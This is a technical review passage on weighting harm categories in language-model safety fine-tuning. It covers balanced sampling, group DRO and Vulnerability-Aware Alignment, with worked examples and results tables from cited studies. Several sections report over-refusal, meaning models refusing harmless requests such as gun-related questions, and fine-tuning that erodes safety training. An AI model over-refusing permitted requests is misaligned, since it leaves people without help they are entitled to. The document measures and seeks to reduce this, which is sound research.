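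*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) notes that balanced sampling and inverse-frequency weights are equivalent only in expectation. Single training steps can differ a lot. With inverse-frequency weights and 32 random examples per step, the weight on weapons is zero when a step contains no weapons example, about 23% when it contains one, and about 58% when it contains four. Balanced sampling puts 10 or 11 weapons examples into a typical step, so its gradients are steadier.

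Neither scheme corrects for answer length. With the token counts from the earlier example (20 for a weapons refusal, 100 for other answers), averaging the loss over tokens gives weapons 9% of the weight under balanced sampling instead of a third. Averaging the loss within each example and then across examples avoids this.

### Difficulty and memorization

Balanced sampling removes only the effect of category size. If the three categories had equal numbers of examples, it would be identical to average-loss training, even with the weapons loss at three times the fraud loss. Suppose further training could produce either a model with category losses of 0.20, 0.30 and 1.40, with weapons last, or one with losses of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The balanced loss is 0.63 for the first model and 0.65 for the second, so balanced training favours the first, although its weapons loss has risen from 1.20 to 1.40.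 Worst-category training favours the second, whose highest loss is 0.70.

Balancing can also waste weight on a category that is small but easy. A fourth category of 20 defamation examples with a mean loss of 0.10 would get a quarter of the weight, yet cutting its loss to zero would lower the balanced loss by only 0.025.

A developer can account for some categories being harder than others by setting the weights by hand and training one model per setting. With few categories, this is a serious alternative to an adaptive method. Using nonzero weights in steps of 5%, three categories allow 171 combinations, of which a developer might reasonably try five or ten. Ten categories allow 92,378. An algorithm that adjusts the weights during a single run therefore saves the most effort when there are many categories.

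Balanced sampling also repeats the examples in small categories many times. Over three passes of 1,000 draws each, it uses each weapons example about 20 times and each fraud example about 1.4 times. The model can memorize the 50 weapons refusals and reach a training loss near zero without handling new weapons requests any better. Inverse-frequency weights carry the same risk, because a few steps on a heavily weighted example move the model about as far as many steps on a lightly weighted one. Capping each category at 50 examples avoids the repetition but discards 85% of the data.

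*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in image and text classifiers. Some models reached 100% accuracy on the worst group's training examples but did much worse on new ones. Under balanced sampling and group DRO, worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined, while it stayed stable for models trained with every group cut to the size of the smallest. Without early stopping and strong weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points under balanced sampling, about 10 under group DRO, and 1.5 when groups were cut to equal size.

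A known result about linear classifiers partly explains why fixed weights can lose their effect during long training. If a linear classifier can separate all its training examples, long training without regularization ends at the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends only on the examples closest to it. Increasing those examples' weights in the loss doesn't move it, though deleting some of them can. No comparable theorem covers language models. Safety fine-tuning often lasts only one to three passes over the data, which is probably short enough for weights to matter, but their effect will probably fade with longer training.

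### Balancing against group DRO in classification

Idrissi and colleagues ran a well-known comparison of simple balancing and group DRO on four benchmarks: recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities (CelebA), telling water birds from land birds (Waterbirds), judging whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI), and detecting toxic online comments (CivilComments). Each group combined the correct label with a second attribute, such as blond men or water birds pictured on land. For each method on each benchmark, they tried 50 random hyperparameter settings and ran each setting five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

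| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 39 |
| Balanced sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 33 |
| Capping at the smallest group | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 39 |

Balancing gained about five points over average-loss training, and group DRO gained another two. Group DRO's entire lead comes from MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, capping averaged 82.2 and group DRO 81.3, and capping ran about seven times faster. Group DRO might have done somewhat better with tuning, because its weight step size, which sets how fast weight moves towards high-loss groups, was fixed at 0.1.

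MultiNLI is the more interesting case for safety. Its misleading cue is negation words such as "never", which make a contradiction more likely but appear in only a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that full balancing went too far on this dataset, discarding or neglecting much useful data to remove a mild problem, while group DRO could shift the weights only as far as needed.

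In these benchmarks, a classifier fails on blond men because it has learned to predict hair colour from gender, and balanced data break that shortcut. A language model may instead fail on weapons requests just because they are hard. The nearest safety equivalent to the shortcut is over-refusal, where the model refuses anything that mentions a gun, relying on the topic as a bird classifier relies on a watery background. The classification results are therefore better evidence about balancing harmful requests against their harmless look-alikes than about balancing fraud against self-harm.

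Later work mostly finds that balance matters. Hill and colleagues studied a low-compute fix that trains a classifier normally, then resets its last layer and retrains only that layer on held-out data. They found that it helped mainly when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and did no better than average-loss training when the balance was the same, though it had previously seemed to help even with imbalanced held-out data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a library for testing robustness to changes in where data come from, recommends resampling and reweighting as fast methods with no extra hyperparameters. It also cites 2024 work on pre-trained models in which fine-tuning on a small balanced set gave much more robust models than fine-tuning on a large imbalanced one.

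Group DRO's record against more refined balancing is mixed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that it usually corrected more than retraining the last layer on group-balanced data, though it needed more compute, and less than two specialized methods for removing shortcuts. On one synthetic image set, group DRO raised accuracy on the rare groups from near zero to about half but lowered accuracy on the common ones. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gave each training example its own weight, which beat group DRO and also beat the balanced last-layer method by one point on average.

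How the groups are defined can matter as much as which method is used. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), both resampling and group DRO had lower worst-group accuracy than the untreated baseline for some ways of dividing the same data.

The closest result for large language models is in *STaR-DRO* (2026), which fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on a task with nine groups that are not harm categories. Standard group DRO reached a lower loss than plain supervised fine-tuning, and a stabilized version cut the loss per group by a further 34.4% on average. That comparison did not include balanced sampling, so it doesn't show how much of the gain balanced sampling would have produced.

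The choice of final model can distort any of these comparisons. When Idrissi and colleagues picked models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, every method lost between 10 and 24 points. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. In safety work, this means selecting the checkpoint for every method, including average-loss training, by its worst category on held-out requests, with the same limit on over-refusal. Otherwise a worst-category method may win only because its developer also used category labels to choose the checkpoint.

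### Category balancing in safety fine-tuning

The most direct test of balancing by harm category is in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples from a pool of 2,483, which a language model had labeled by harm category. The baseline drew safety examples at random, and the balanced sample drew equally from every category. A third version also drew equally, but only from examples in which the answer refuses a harmful request. The pool also contains other kinds of example, including needless refusals, such as a refusal to answer a question about Kentucky's laws on store robberies.

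The table gives the average harm score, from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe), of the models' answers to 700 harmful prompts. Without safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Balanced by category | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Balanced, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

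Balancing by category helped a little, most clearly at 150 examples, but the advantage had almost disappeared by 500. At the smaller sizes, restricting the sample to refusals gave a further gain that was about as large or larger. Increasing the random sample from 50 to 500 examples lowered the score by 1.52, far more than any change in how the researchers chose the examples. The refusals-only method also beat random sampling on four other models at both sizes tested, by 0.02 to 0.23.

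The scores are averages over all 14 harm categories, so they don't show whether balancing improved the worst category, which is its purpose. Over-refusal on XSTest rose as the number of safety examples grew. Pham and colleagues therefore recommend a small, well-chosen sample, though the harm score was still falling at 1,000 examples.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the refusals-only balanced method on three safety-trained models. They fine-tuned each model on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over the seven tasks and three safety benchmarks.

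| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

The balanced sample beat the random one in all six comparisons, but it also contained only refusals. Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm done by random BeaverTails examples to noise in that data set, and keeping only refusals would remove much of that noise without any balancing. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 were still less safe with the balanced sample than with no added safety data. The source of the examples mattered more than the sampling method, since random examples from Aegis beat balanced ones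 from BeaverTails on every model.

DataRx selects examples by what the model currently gets wrong. It measures how strongly the model's internal state resembles a refusal, first with the safe reference answer and then with the model's own answer, and picks the examples with the largest difference. A simpler experiment in the same paper isolates this principle. Zhang and colleagues split harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal as its target. Fine-tuning on the prompts the model had answered unsafely gave lower unsafe response rates in all three models. Category size plays no part in this result, which favours putting weight where the model fails, as worst-category training does. However, DataRx chooses individual examples once, before training, while a worst-category objective keeps adjusting the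 weights of whole categories.

Adding more safety data did not always make the models safer. In runs on a mathematics task, higher proportions of BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced unsafe answers, but a larger share sometimes raised them again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to those, but they did not test this explanation. When safety improved, over-refusal generally rose too.

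Developers also balance the data for guard models, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 811,897 of 1.12 million checked examples, aiming for about 55% safe, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline. It limited the largest of nine risk types while keeping the rare ones. The model's average F1 (a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms, with 1 as the best score) was 0.878, against 0.858 for Qwen3Guard-8B, which is built on a network twice the size.

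Liu and colleagues never trained on unbalanced data, so the lead is not reliable evidence about the effect of balancing. Their simplest version, trained on the balanced examples without the paper's additions, scored 0.851. Extra training on examples that the model had misjudged all three times raised the score from 0.860 to 0.864, and a later round of DPO on examples it judged inconsistently raised it to 0.878.

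### A case with little left to balance

Plain supervised fine-tuning alone can close most category gaps when the training data have the right form. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can answer a question about an image by marking a point or a box instead of writing text. Such models often refuse a harmful question in text but mark the target when asked to point to it. On a benchmark with 15 harm categories, Qwen3-VL-8B refused between 0% and 33% of harmful pointing requests, depending on the category.

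The researchers fine-tuned two models without category weights on 120 to 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests with helpful answers, and 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks. Afterwards, every version of both models refused at least 85.7% of harmful pointing requests in each of the 15 categories. The scoring counted an empty output as a refusal, so a model that had lost the ability to point could have scored well, but accuracy on ordinary pointing tasks barely changed.

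Refusal rates stayed low in one category when requests asked for a text answer. After the two versions of the training, Qwen3-VL refused 76% and 62% of the requests in this category, compared with 93% and 87% overall. The percentages are consistent with a category of 21 requests, which would give the lower figure a 95% interval of about 41% to 79%. The category is a plausible target for a worst-category objective, but it has too few requests to show whether the objective worked.

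The contents of the training set mattered much more than any weighting could have. Without the harmless examples, the model refused 68% of harmless pointing requests in one control set and all of them in the other. With the full mixture, it refused at most 5.3% in either set. On MOSSBench, a benchmark unrelated to the training data, over-refusal still rose from 15% to 25% for one version of Qwen3-VL. When the researchers removed all safety examples that involved pointing and kept only the text ones, refusal of harmful pointing requests fell to between 0% and 3%, below the untrained model's rate. Category weights cannot fix this, because a category without examples has no loss to weight.

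The same limit applies to kinds of harm that the training data leave out. On robot-safety requests that Shayegani and colleagues held back from training, the first version of Qwen3-VL, trained on 120 refusals, refused 97% of pointing requests that would harm a person, but only 59% of those that would damage the robot and 64% of those that would damage property. A version trained on 300 refusals in a different format refused 87% of the robot-damage requests and 86% of the property-damage requests. The number and format of refusals changed together, so their effects can't be separated, but neither change involved weighting the worst category.

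## Group DRO in supervised safety fine-tuning

Group DRO recomputes the category weights at every training step from the current losses, whereas balanced sampling and inverse-frequency weights stay fixed throughout training. Under group DRO, a category gains weight while the model's loss on it is higher than on the others, and loses weight once its loss is lower.

### The weight update, step by step

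Sagawa and colleagues designed their algorithm for image and text classifiers, but nothing in it depends on the kind of model. It needs a category label for every training example, starting weights (usually $1/K$ for each of $K$ categories) and a weight step size $\eta_q$. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch that includes examples from every category.
2. Compute $L_k$, the model's mean loss on the batch's examples from category $k$.
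3. Multiply each category weight by $e^{\eta_q L_k}$.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Update the model with one gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_k q_k L_k$.

Steps 3 and 4 together are the exponential weight update:

$$q_k \leftarrow \frac{q_k\, e^{\eta_q L_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j\, e^{\eta_q L_j}}$$

In the running example, the mean losses are 0.40 for fraud, 0.60 for self-harm and 1.20 for weapons. With a step size of 1, the exponentials of these losses are 1.49, 1.82 and 3.32. Because the starting weights are equal, the new weights are these values divided by their sum of 6.63, which gives 0.22, 0.27 and 0.50. The table repeats the update with the losses held fixed.

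| Steps taken | Weight on fraud | Weight on self-harm | Weight on weapons | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 1.16 |

After five steps, the weighted loss is close to the worst-category loss of 1.20. In real training, the weapons loss would fall as that category gained weight, so the weights would move more slowly than they do here.

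Only the differences between losses affect the weights. Adding 0.5 to all three losses would leave the weights unchanged, because the common factor cancels in step 4. The weights also depend on every earlier step, since each is proportional to its starting value times the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the sum of that category's past losses. If the three losses became equal after step five, weapons would keep its weight of 0.94. Its weight falls only when its loss drops below the others, and if that loss stayed 0.20 below fraud's, the two weights would take another 20 steps to meet. Equal losses alone therefore don't make the weights uniform, although Chen and colleagues expect uniform weights once the model learns all groups equally well.

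A step size of 1 is convenient for a worked example. Three passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 32 take about 94 steps, and with a step size of 0.01 the weapons weight would reach only 0.49 by the end, even if its loss never improved. A step size that is too large makes the weights swing from one category to another.

Two easy batching mistakes can give weapons examples too little weight. Random batches sometimes contain no weapons examples, and some code records a missing category's loss as zero. Starting from equal weights, one such batch would cut the weapons weight from 0.33 to 0.23, although weapons has the highest loss. The other mistake is to draw examples at random, multiply each one's loss by its category weight and average over the batch. Each category's influence then depends on its size as well as its weight. With category weights of 0.22, 0.27 and 0.50, weapons would hold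 about 10% of the total weight instead of 50%.

The exponential form comes from a compromise between moving weight to the worst category and staying near the old weights. Chen and colleagues derive it by choosing the new weights that maximize

$$\eta_q \sum_k q_k L_k \;-\; \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{q_k^{\text{old}}}$$

The first term is larger when more weight is on high-loss categories. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new weights are from the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights constrained to sum to one, gives $\log(q_k/q_k^{\text{old}}) = \eta_q L_k$ plus a constant, which is the update above. In the example, the expression equals 0.73 with equal weights and $1.20 - \log 3$, or 0.10, with all the weight on weapons. The weights 0.22, 0.27 and 0.50 give 0.79, the highest possible value.

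Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex. After $T$ steps, they average the model's parameters over all steps. The expected gap between that average model's worst-category loss and the lowest achievable one is at most

$$2K\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log K)}{T}}$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Going from three categories to ten takes at least 11 times as many for the same bound. A language model's loss isn't convex, and developers normally deploy the final model rather than an average over training, so the theorem guarantees nothing for safety fine-tuning. The algorithm is at least cheap: a pass over the data took less than 5% longer than ordinary training in their experiments.

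### When the model fits its training data

The update uses only training losses, and a large model can fit a small safety data set almost perfectly. Suppose the losses have dropped to 0.01 for fraud, 0.01 for self-harm and 0.02 for weapons, and the three categories have equal weights. One update with a step size of 1 moves the weapons weight from 0.333 to 0.336. The gradients are also close to zero, so no choice of category weights would change the model much. The model's loss on new weapons requests could still be 1.00.

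Sagawa and colleagues showed this in 2019 on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, three of the classification benchmarks that Idrissi and colleagues later used. They trained some models until the models fitted the training data, and stopped training others after a few passes through it. The table gives the percent accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

| Benchmark | Full training, average loss | Full training, group DRO | Early stopping, average loss | Early stopping, group DRO |
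|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With full training, group DRO barely changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI, though it helped on Waterbirds. With early stopping, it improved worst-group accuracy substantially on all three datasets but lowered average accuracy by one to three points.

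The other remedy is regularization, here a penalty on large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised the usual penalty a thousandfold for CelebA and ten-thousandfold for Waterbirds, and group DRO then reached worst-group accuracies of 86.7% and 84.6%. Both remedies stop the model from fitting every training example, so it has to do worse on some of them. Under average-loss training those are examples from the rare group, which group DRO protects. Both remedies also narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, so the rare group keeps most of its gains on new data.

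Comparing group DRO with average-loss training under early stopping exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because stopping early made the average-loss models much worse on two benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues also searched over many settings and kept the best for each method. The worst-group results on the three benchmarks were 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for average-loss training, 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8% for balanced sampling, and 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. Group DRO led balanced sampling by about 3, 6 and 13 points. In a later comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, which tuned every method more, group DRO did less well relative to balanced sampling on all three benchmarks than it had here.

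Early stopping seems the better choice for a language model, because the stronger penalty gave similar or worse worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, the only text benchmark of the three. To do this, the developer tracks training and held-out loss separately for each category. When the training loss for weapons keeps falling but the held-out loss has stopped falling, further passes or more weight on the category only deepen the memorization.

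### The correction for small categories

Even a well-regularized model fits small groups more closely than large ones. In the Waterbirds experiment with the stronger penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images in the smallest group, which had 56 training examples. The drop was only 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that depends on its size:

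$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{k}\left\{ L_k(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_k}} \right\}$$

The developer tunes the constant $C$, and the square root follows the form of standard bounds on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The algorithm adds the term in step 3, where it raises the weight of small categories. For fixed category weights, the term doesn't change the gradient in step 5 because it doesn't depend on the model.

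Suppose training has brought the losses in the running example to 0.25 for fraud, 0.30 for self-harm and 0.10 for weapons, and the weapons loss is low largely because the model has memorized the 50 weapons refusals. Self-harm now has the highest loss, so plain group DRO moves weight away from weapons. With $C = 3$, the extra terms are 0.11, 0.19 and 0.42, and the corrected losses are 0.36, 0.49 and 0.52. Weapons keeps gaining weight because its corrected loss is the highest.

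On Waterbirds, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the smallest group had 1,387 examples, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. The best value of $C$ on Waterbirds was 2. At 4, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

The term can be far too large for very small categories. With $C = 3$, a category of 10 requests about explosives would get an extra 0.95, more than most of the losses in the example, and would receive most of the weight however well the model handled it. The term also assumes that size alone determines how badly the model generalizes within a category, though the model probably learns more from 50 varied requests than from 50 paraphrases of one. Tuning $C$ requires held-out examples from every category, which leaves small categories with even fewer for training.

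Oren and colleagues subtract each topic's inherent difficulty from its loss. A developer can apply this adjustment together with the correction because both are constants, though each adds a quantity to estimate.

### A safety filter with twelve groups

One use of group DRO in safety is to train a classifier that screens prompts before they reach an image generator. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested existing filters on prompts in standard American English and on the same prompts rewritten by a language model in five other varieties of English, such as Chicano and Jamaican English. One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English.

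They then retrained a filter of the same type, built on the small language model DistilBERT. Each of the 12 training groups combined one of the six varieties of English with a toxic or benign label, so the groups did not follow the 14 harm categories of the toxic prompts. They compared average-loss training on random batches, average-loss training on group-balanced batches, and group DRO on group-balanced batches, with ten training seeds for each. They kept the training set size fixed and varied the share of standard English.

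When that share was 99.0% or lower, every method exceeded 99% accuracy on the worst group. At 99.5%, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% for average-loss training, 90.8% with balanced batches and 91.5% for group DRO, so nearly all of the gain came from the balanced batches. Kim and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call balanced sampling the most practical remedy when data are this scarce.

Even the gain from balancing is uncertain. The standard deviation across seeds was 17 to 20 points, so the standard error of a ten-run average is about 5 or 6. If the runs are independent, group DRO's seven-point lead over average-loss training is smaller than the standard error of that difference. Much of the variation comes from how few training examples the smaller groups have. The training set has roughly 4,150 prompts, so at 99.5% standard English it contains about 20 in other varieties, or two per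 group, which is too few for any weighting method to learn much from. A filter trained on equal shares of all six varieties reached 99.95% on the worst group.

The filter's errors on dialect prompts were almost all false alarms on harmless text. The gap between varieties in detecting toxic prompts was at most 0.07 points in any setting. The rare groups that the filter handled badly were therefore benign, comparable to harmless questions about rifles in a weapons category. If a developer has split each category into harmful and benign groups, it is sensible to try balanced batches over those groups before a worst-group loss.

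### Vulnerability-Aware Alignment

Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (Chen et al., ICML 2025) applies group DRO to the safety fine-tuning of language models. It considers a company that trains a model to be safe and then lets customers fine-tune it on their own data. Customers may include harmful examples, by accident or on purpose, and even harmless data can weaken safe behaviour. The company wants safety training that survives this fine-tuning.

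The method has two groups, and neither is a harm category. Chen and colleagues first imitated a customer, fine-tuning an already safe model on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, mixed with 10% harmful examples. At intervals they checked the model's answer to every prompt in the safety data and counted how often it had become harmful:

$$\text{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}\big(\text{HS}_i^t > \text{HS}_i^0\big)$$

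Here $\text{HS}_i^t$ is 1 if the model's answer to prompt $i$ is harmful at check $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\text{HS}_i^0$ is the value before the customer's fine-tuning, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds. Examples with a count above zero formed the "vulnerable" group and all others the "invulnerable" group. The vulnerable group can therefore include requests from different harm categories, such as fraud and weapons. The experiments test whether group DRO protects safe answers that are easily lost, which may or may not be common in a rare harm category.

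Mostly the same examples were vulnerable in each simulation. Adding 10% or 20% harmful data roughly doubled the number of forgotten examples compared with harmless data alone, but the forgotten sets overlapped heavily. They also overlapped across three different customer tasks. When the researchers shifted the model's parameters slightly, the loss rose faster on vulnerable examples than on the others.

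That observation led to the second part of the method, a weight-perturbation term. (The weights here are the model's parameters, not the category weights.) For each group, Chen and colleagues compute the loss at the current parameters and again after a small step in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest:

$$f_i(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \ell_i(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\|}$$

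$\alpha$ is the step length. For a small step, the second loss is about $\ell_i(\theta) + \alpha\|\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\|$, so it penalizes a group whose loss rises steeply around the current parameters. $\lambda$ increases from 0 to 1 during training, so by the end group DRO compares the two groups only on their loss after the shift. This shifted loss can stay well above zero even when the model has memorized its training examples. That may be part of why group DRO still had an effect after five passes over a small data set, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

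They also use the category weights as probabilities for drawing one category at random at each step, and train only on examples from that category, rather than multiplying losses by the weights. They measure the loss only for the category drawn, so they divide it by the category's probability to make up for the steps in which it isn't drawn. This gives the right value on average, but single steps are noisy. With the three equal weights and losses of the running example, drawing fraud would give it an adjusted loss of $0.40/(1/3) = 1.20$, and with a step size of 1 its weight would jump from 0.33 to 0.62, even though fraud has the lowest loss. This version therefore needs a much smaller step size than the one that measures every category in every batch.

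Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 2,000 safe examples based on BeaverTails, for five epochs with a batch size of eight. They then fine-tuned the model on one of four customer tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general instructions (AlpacaEval). In each task's data, 10% of the examples were harmful. The harmful score is an unsafe response rate, the percentage of unseen harmful instructions that got an answer a moderation model classed as harmful. The table lists it next to the scores of three earlier defences.

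| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety tuning | 32.9 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| RepNoise | 27.9 | 27.3 | 41.8 | 34.7 | 32.9 |
| Vaccine | 27.7 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Booster | 25.9 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Vulnerability-Aware Alignment | 20.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 27.1 | 24.8 |

The new method had the lowest harmfulness score on every task, and its average accuracy on the customers' tasks was about the same as with standard tuning (56.8% against 56.2%). It also scored lower with other shares of harmful data. On SST-2, it scored 12.4% against 23.1% for standard tuning with no harmful examples, and 25.3% against 38.8% with 20% harmful examples. A model that gives harmful answers to a quarter of harmful instructions is still far from safe, and the paper presents the method as a way to reduce risk.

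On Qwen2.5 7B, Chen and colleagues' method gave a harmful score of 22.1% after five passes of customer fine-tuning, compared with 33.1% for standard tuning. They reused the group labels they had computed with Llama 2, and they take the result as evidence that the same examples are fragile in both models. But they did not run this experiment without groups, so the perturbation term alone might account for the improvement.

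The ablations separate the parts of the method. They all use Llama 2 7B and the SST-2 task.

| Version | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0% |
| Without grouping | 26.4% |
| Inverse-frequency sampling of the two groups | 28.6% |
| Vulnerable examples only | 29.3% |
| Standard safety tuning | 32.9% |
| Invulnerable examples only | 34.0% |

The version without grouping appears, from its description, to keep the perturbation term. If it does, that term accounts for about half of the 12.9-point improvement over standard tuning, and group DRO's adaptive sampling of the two groups accounts for the rest.

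Inverse-frequency sampling did worse than no grouping, and nearly nine points worse than the adaptive version. This is the most favourable result for adaptive weights in safety fine-tuning, and it runs contrary to what Kim and colleagues found for their filter. Differences between the groups may explain why. The filter failed on dialects because it had hardly seen any, so showing them more often was enough. The vulnerable examples are also rarer than the others, but they lie where the loss is steeper, and equal sampling doesn't remove that difference in difficulty. Group frequency therefore can't determine the right amount of extra weight. The ablations suggest that too much is harmful, since training only on vulnerable examples scored 29.3%.

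Given the number of test prompts, the choice of prompts could by chance produce a difference of two or three points between versions, so it probably doesn't fully explain a nine-point difference. But the tables don't report variation between training seeds, which Kim and colleagues show can be large. The harmful score is an overall rate, so it can't be used to tell whether any single harm category improved. The study measures harmful answers and task accuracy, but not over-refusal.

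The training takes about 1.5 times the computation of standard tuning, because the perturbation needs an extra gradient and the method applies it increasingly often as training proceeds. A run on a 7B model took under an hour. Forming the groups also requires a simulated customer run, which a developer with ready-made harm categories wouldn't need. Chen and colleagues call the split into two groups relatively simple and suggest using a continuous scale of vulnerability instead.

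### Mixing the worst group with the average

Training on the worst group alone can sacrifice average performance, and one way to limit the damage is to keep the average in the objective. *SFT-GO* (2025) does this for groups of tokens within each answer. A scoring rule marks some tokens as important, for instance rare words with a lot of meaning, and the rest as unimportant. The loss is then a mixture of the ordinary average and the larger of the two groups' average losses. Applied to harm categories, the same objective would be

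$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) + \lambda \max_k L_k(\theta)$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The paper proves that the model with the lowest mixed loss has a worst-group loss no higher than the model with the lowest average loss. The argument is short. The average-loss model already has the lowest possible average. If its worst-group loss were lower as well, it would have the lower mixed loss, which contradicts the assumption that the other model has the lowest. The proof makes no use of tokens, so it holds for harm categories too. It concerns training loss and assumes that training finds the best model, which nobody can check for a neural network.

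A small $\lambda$ can be enough to change which model is preferred. The two candidate models in the first section had losses of 0.30, 0.60 and 2.00 on the three categories for one, and 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80 for the other. The average loss is lower for the first model, but the mixed loss is lower for the second once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.10.

*SFT-GO* fine-tuned two Llama models on general instructions. With Llama 3.1 8B and 1,030 training examples, the mean score across eight benchmarks rose from 45.1 to 47.3 with the best scoring rule, over five seeds. A commonsense test improved by about seven points, while a general knowledge test fell slightly. The training data included no safety data and no benchmark measured refusals, so the results support the objective in general but not its use against harm.

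In the paper, when the scoring rule picked rare words, the loss on those important tokens quickly dropped below the loss on the others. The worst group was then the unimportant one, which contained most of the tokens, so training continued much as it would have without groups. The same could happen with harm categories. If the 50 weapons refusals are nearly identical stock sentences, the model learns them in a few steps, and the worst-category objective turns into extra training on fraud and self-harm.

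### Groups without a worst-group loss

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) train on groups in *Refusing Intent, Not Form* and cite group DRO as related work, but their objective has no worst-group term. Each group is a single request written in several ways, for example as role-play or as a translation task. They rewrote harmless requests in the same ways so that the form alone doesn't indicate whether to refuse.

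The loss uses a score $s$, which is the highest value the model gives to any typical refusal word at the start of its reply minus the highest it gives to any typical answering word there. A positive score means the model leans towards refusing. At each group step, training adds two terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, both computed from the scores of three versions of a request. The first is the variance of $s$ across the versions, which is zero when all three scores are equal. The second pushes the mean score above a margin for harmful requests and below the negative of that margin for harmless ones.

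On Qwen2.5 7B, this raised refusals of rewritten SORRY-Bench requests from 22.1% to 46.7% and lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench from 25.7% to 17.4%. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same rewritten data, the model refused 63.6% of the harmful requests, but its over-refusal rate was 69.7%. Both added terms mattered, since over-refusal was 74.5% with the variance term alone and 48.7% with the margin term alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of rewritten harmful requests rose from 30.5% to 42.2%, but over-refusal also rose, from 30.9% to 38.9%.

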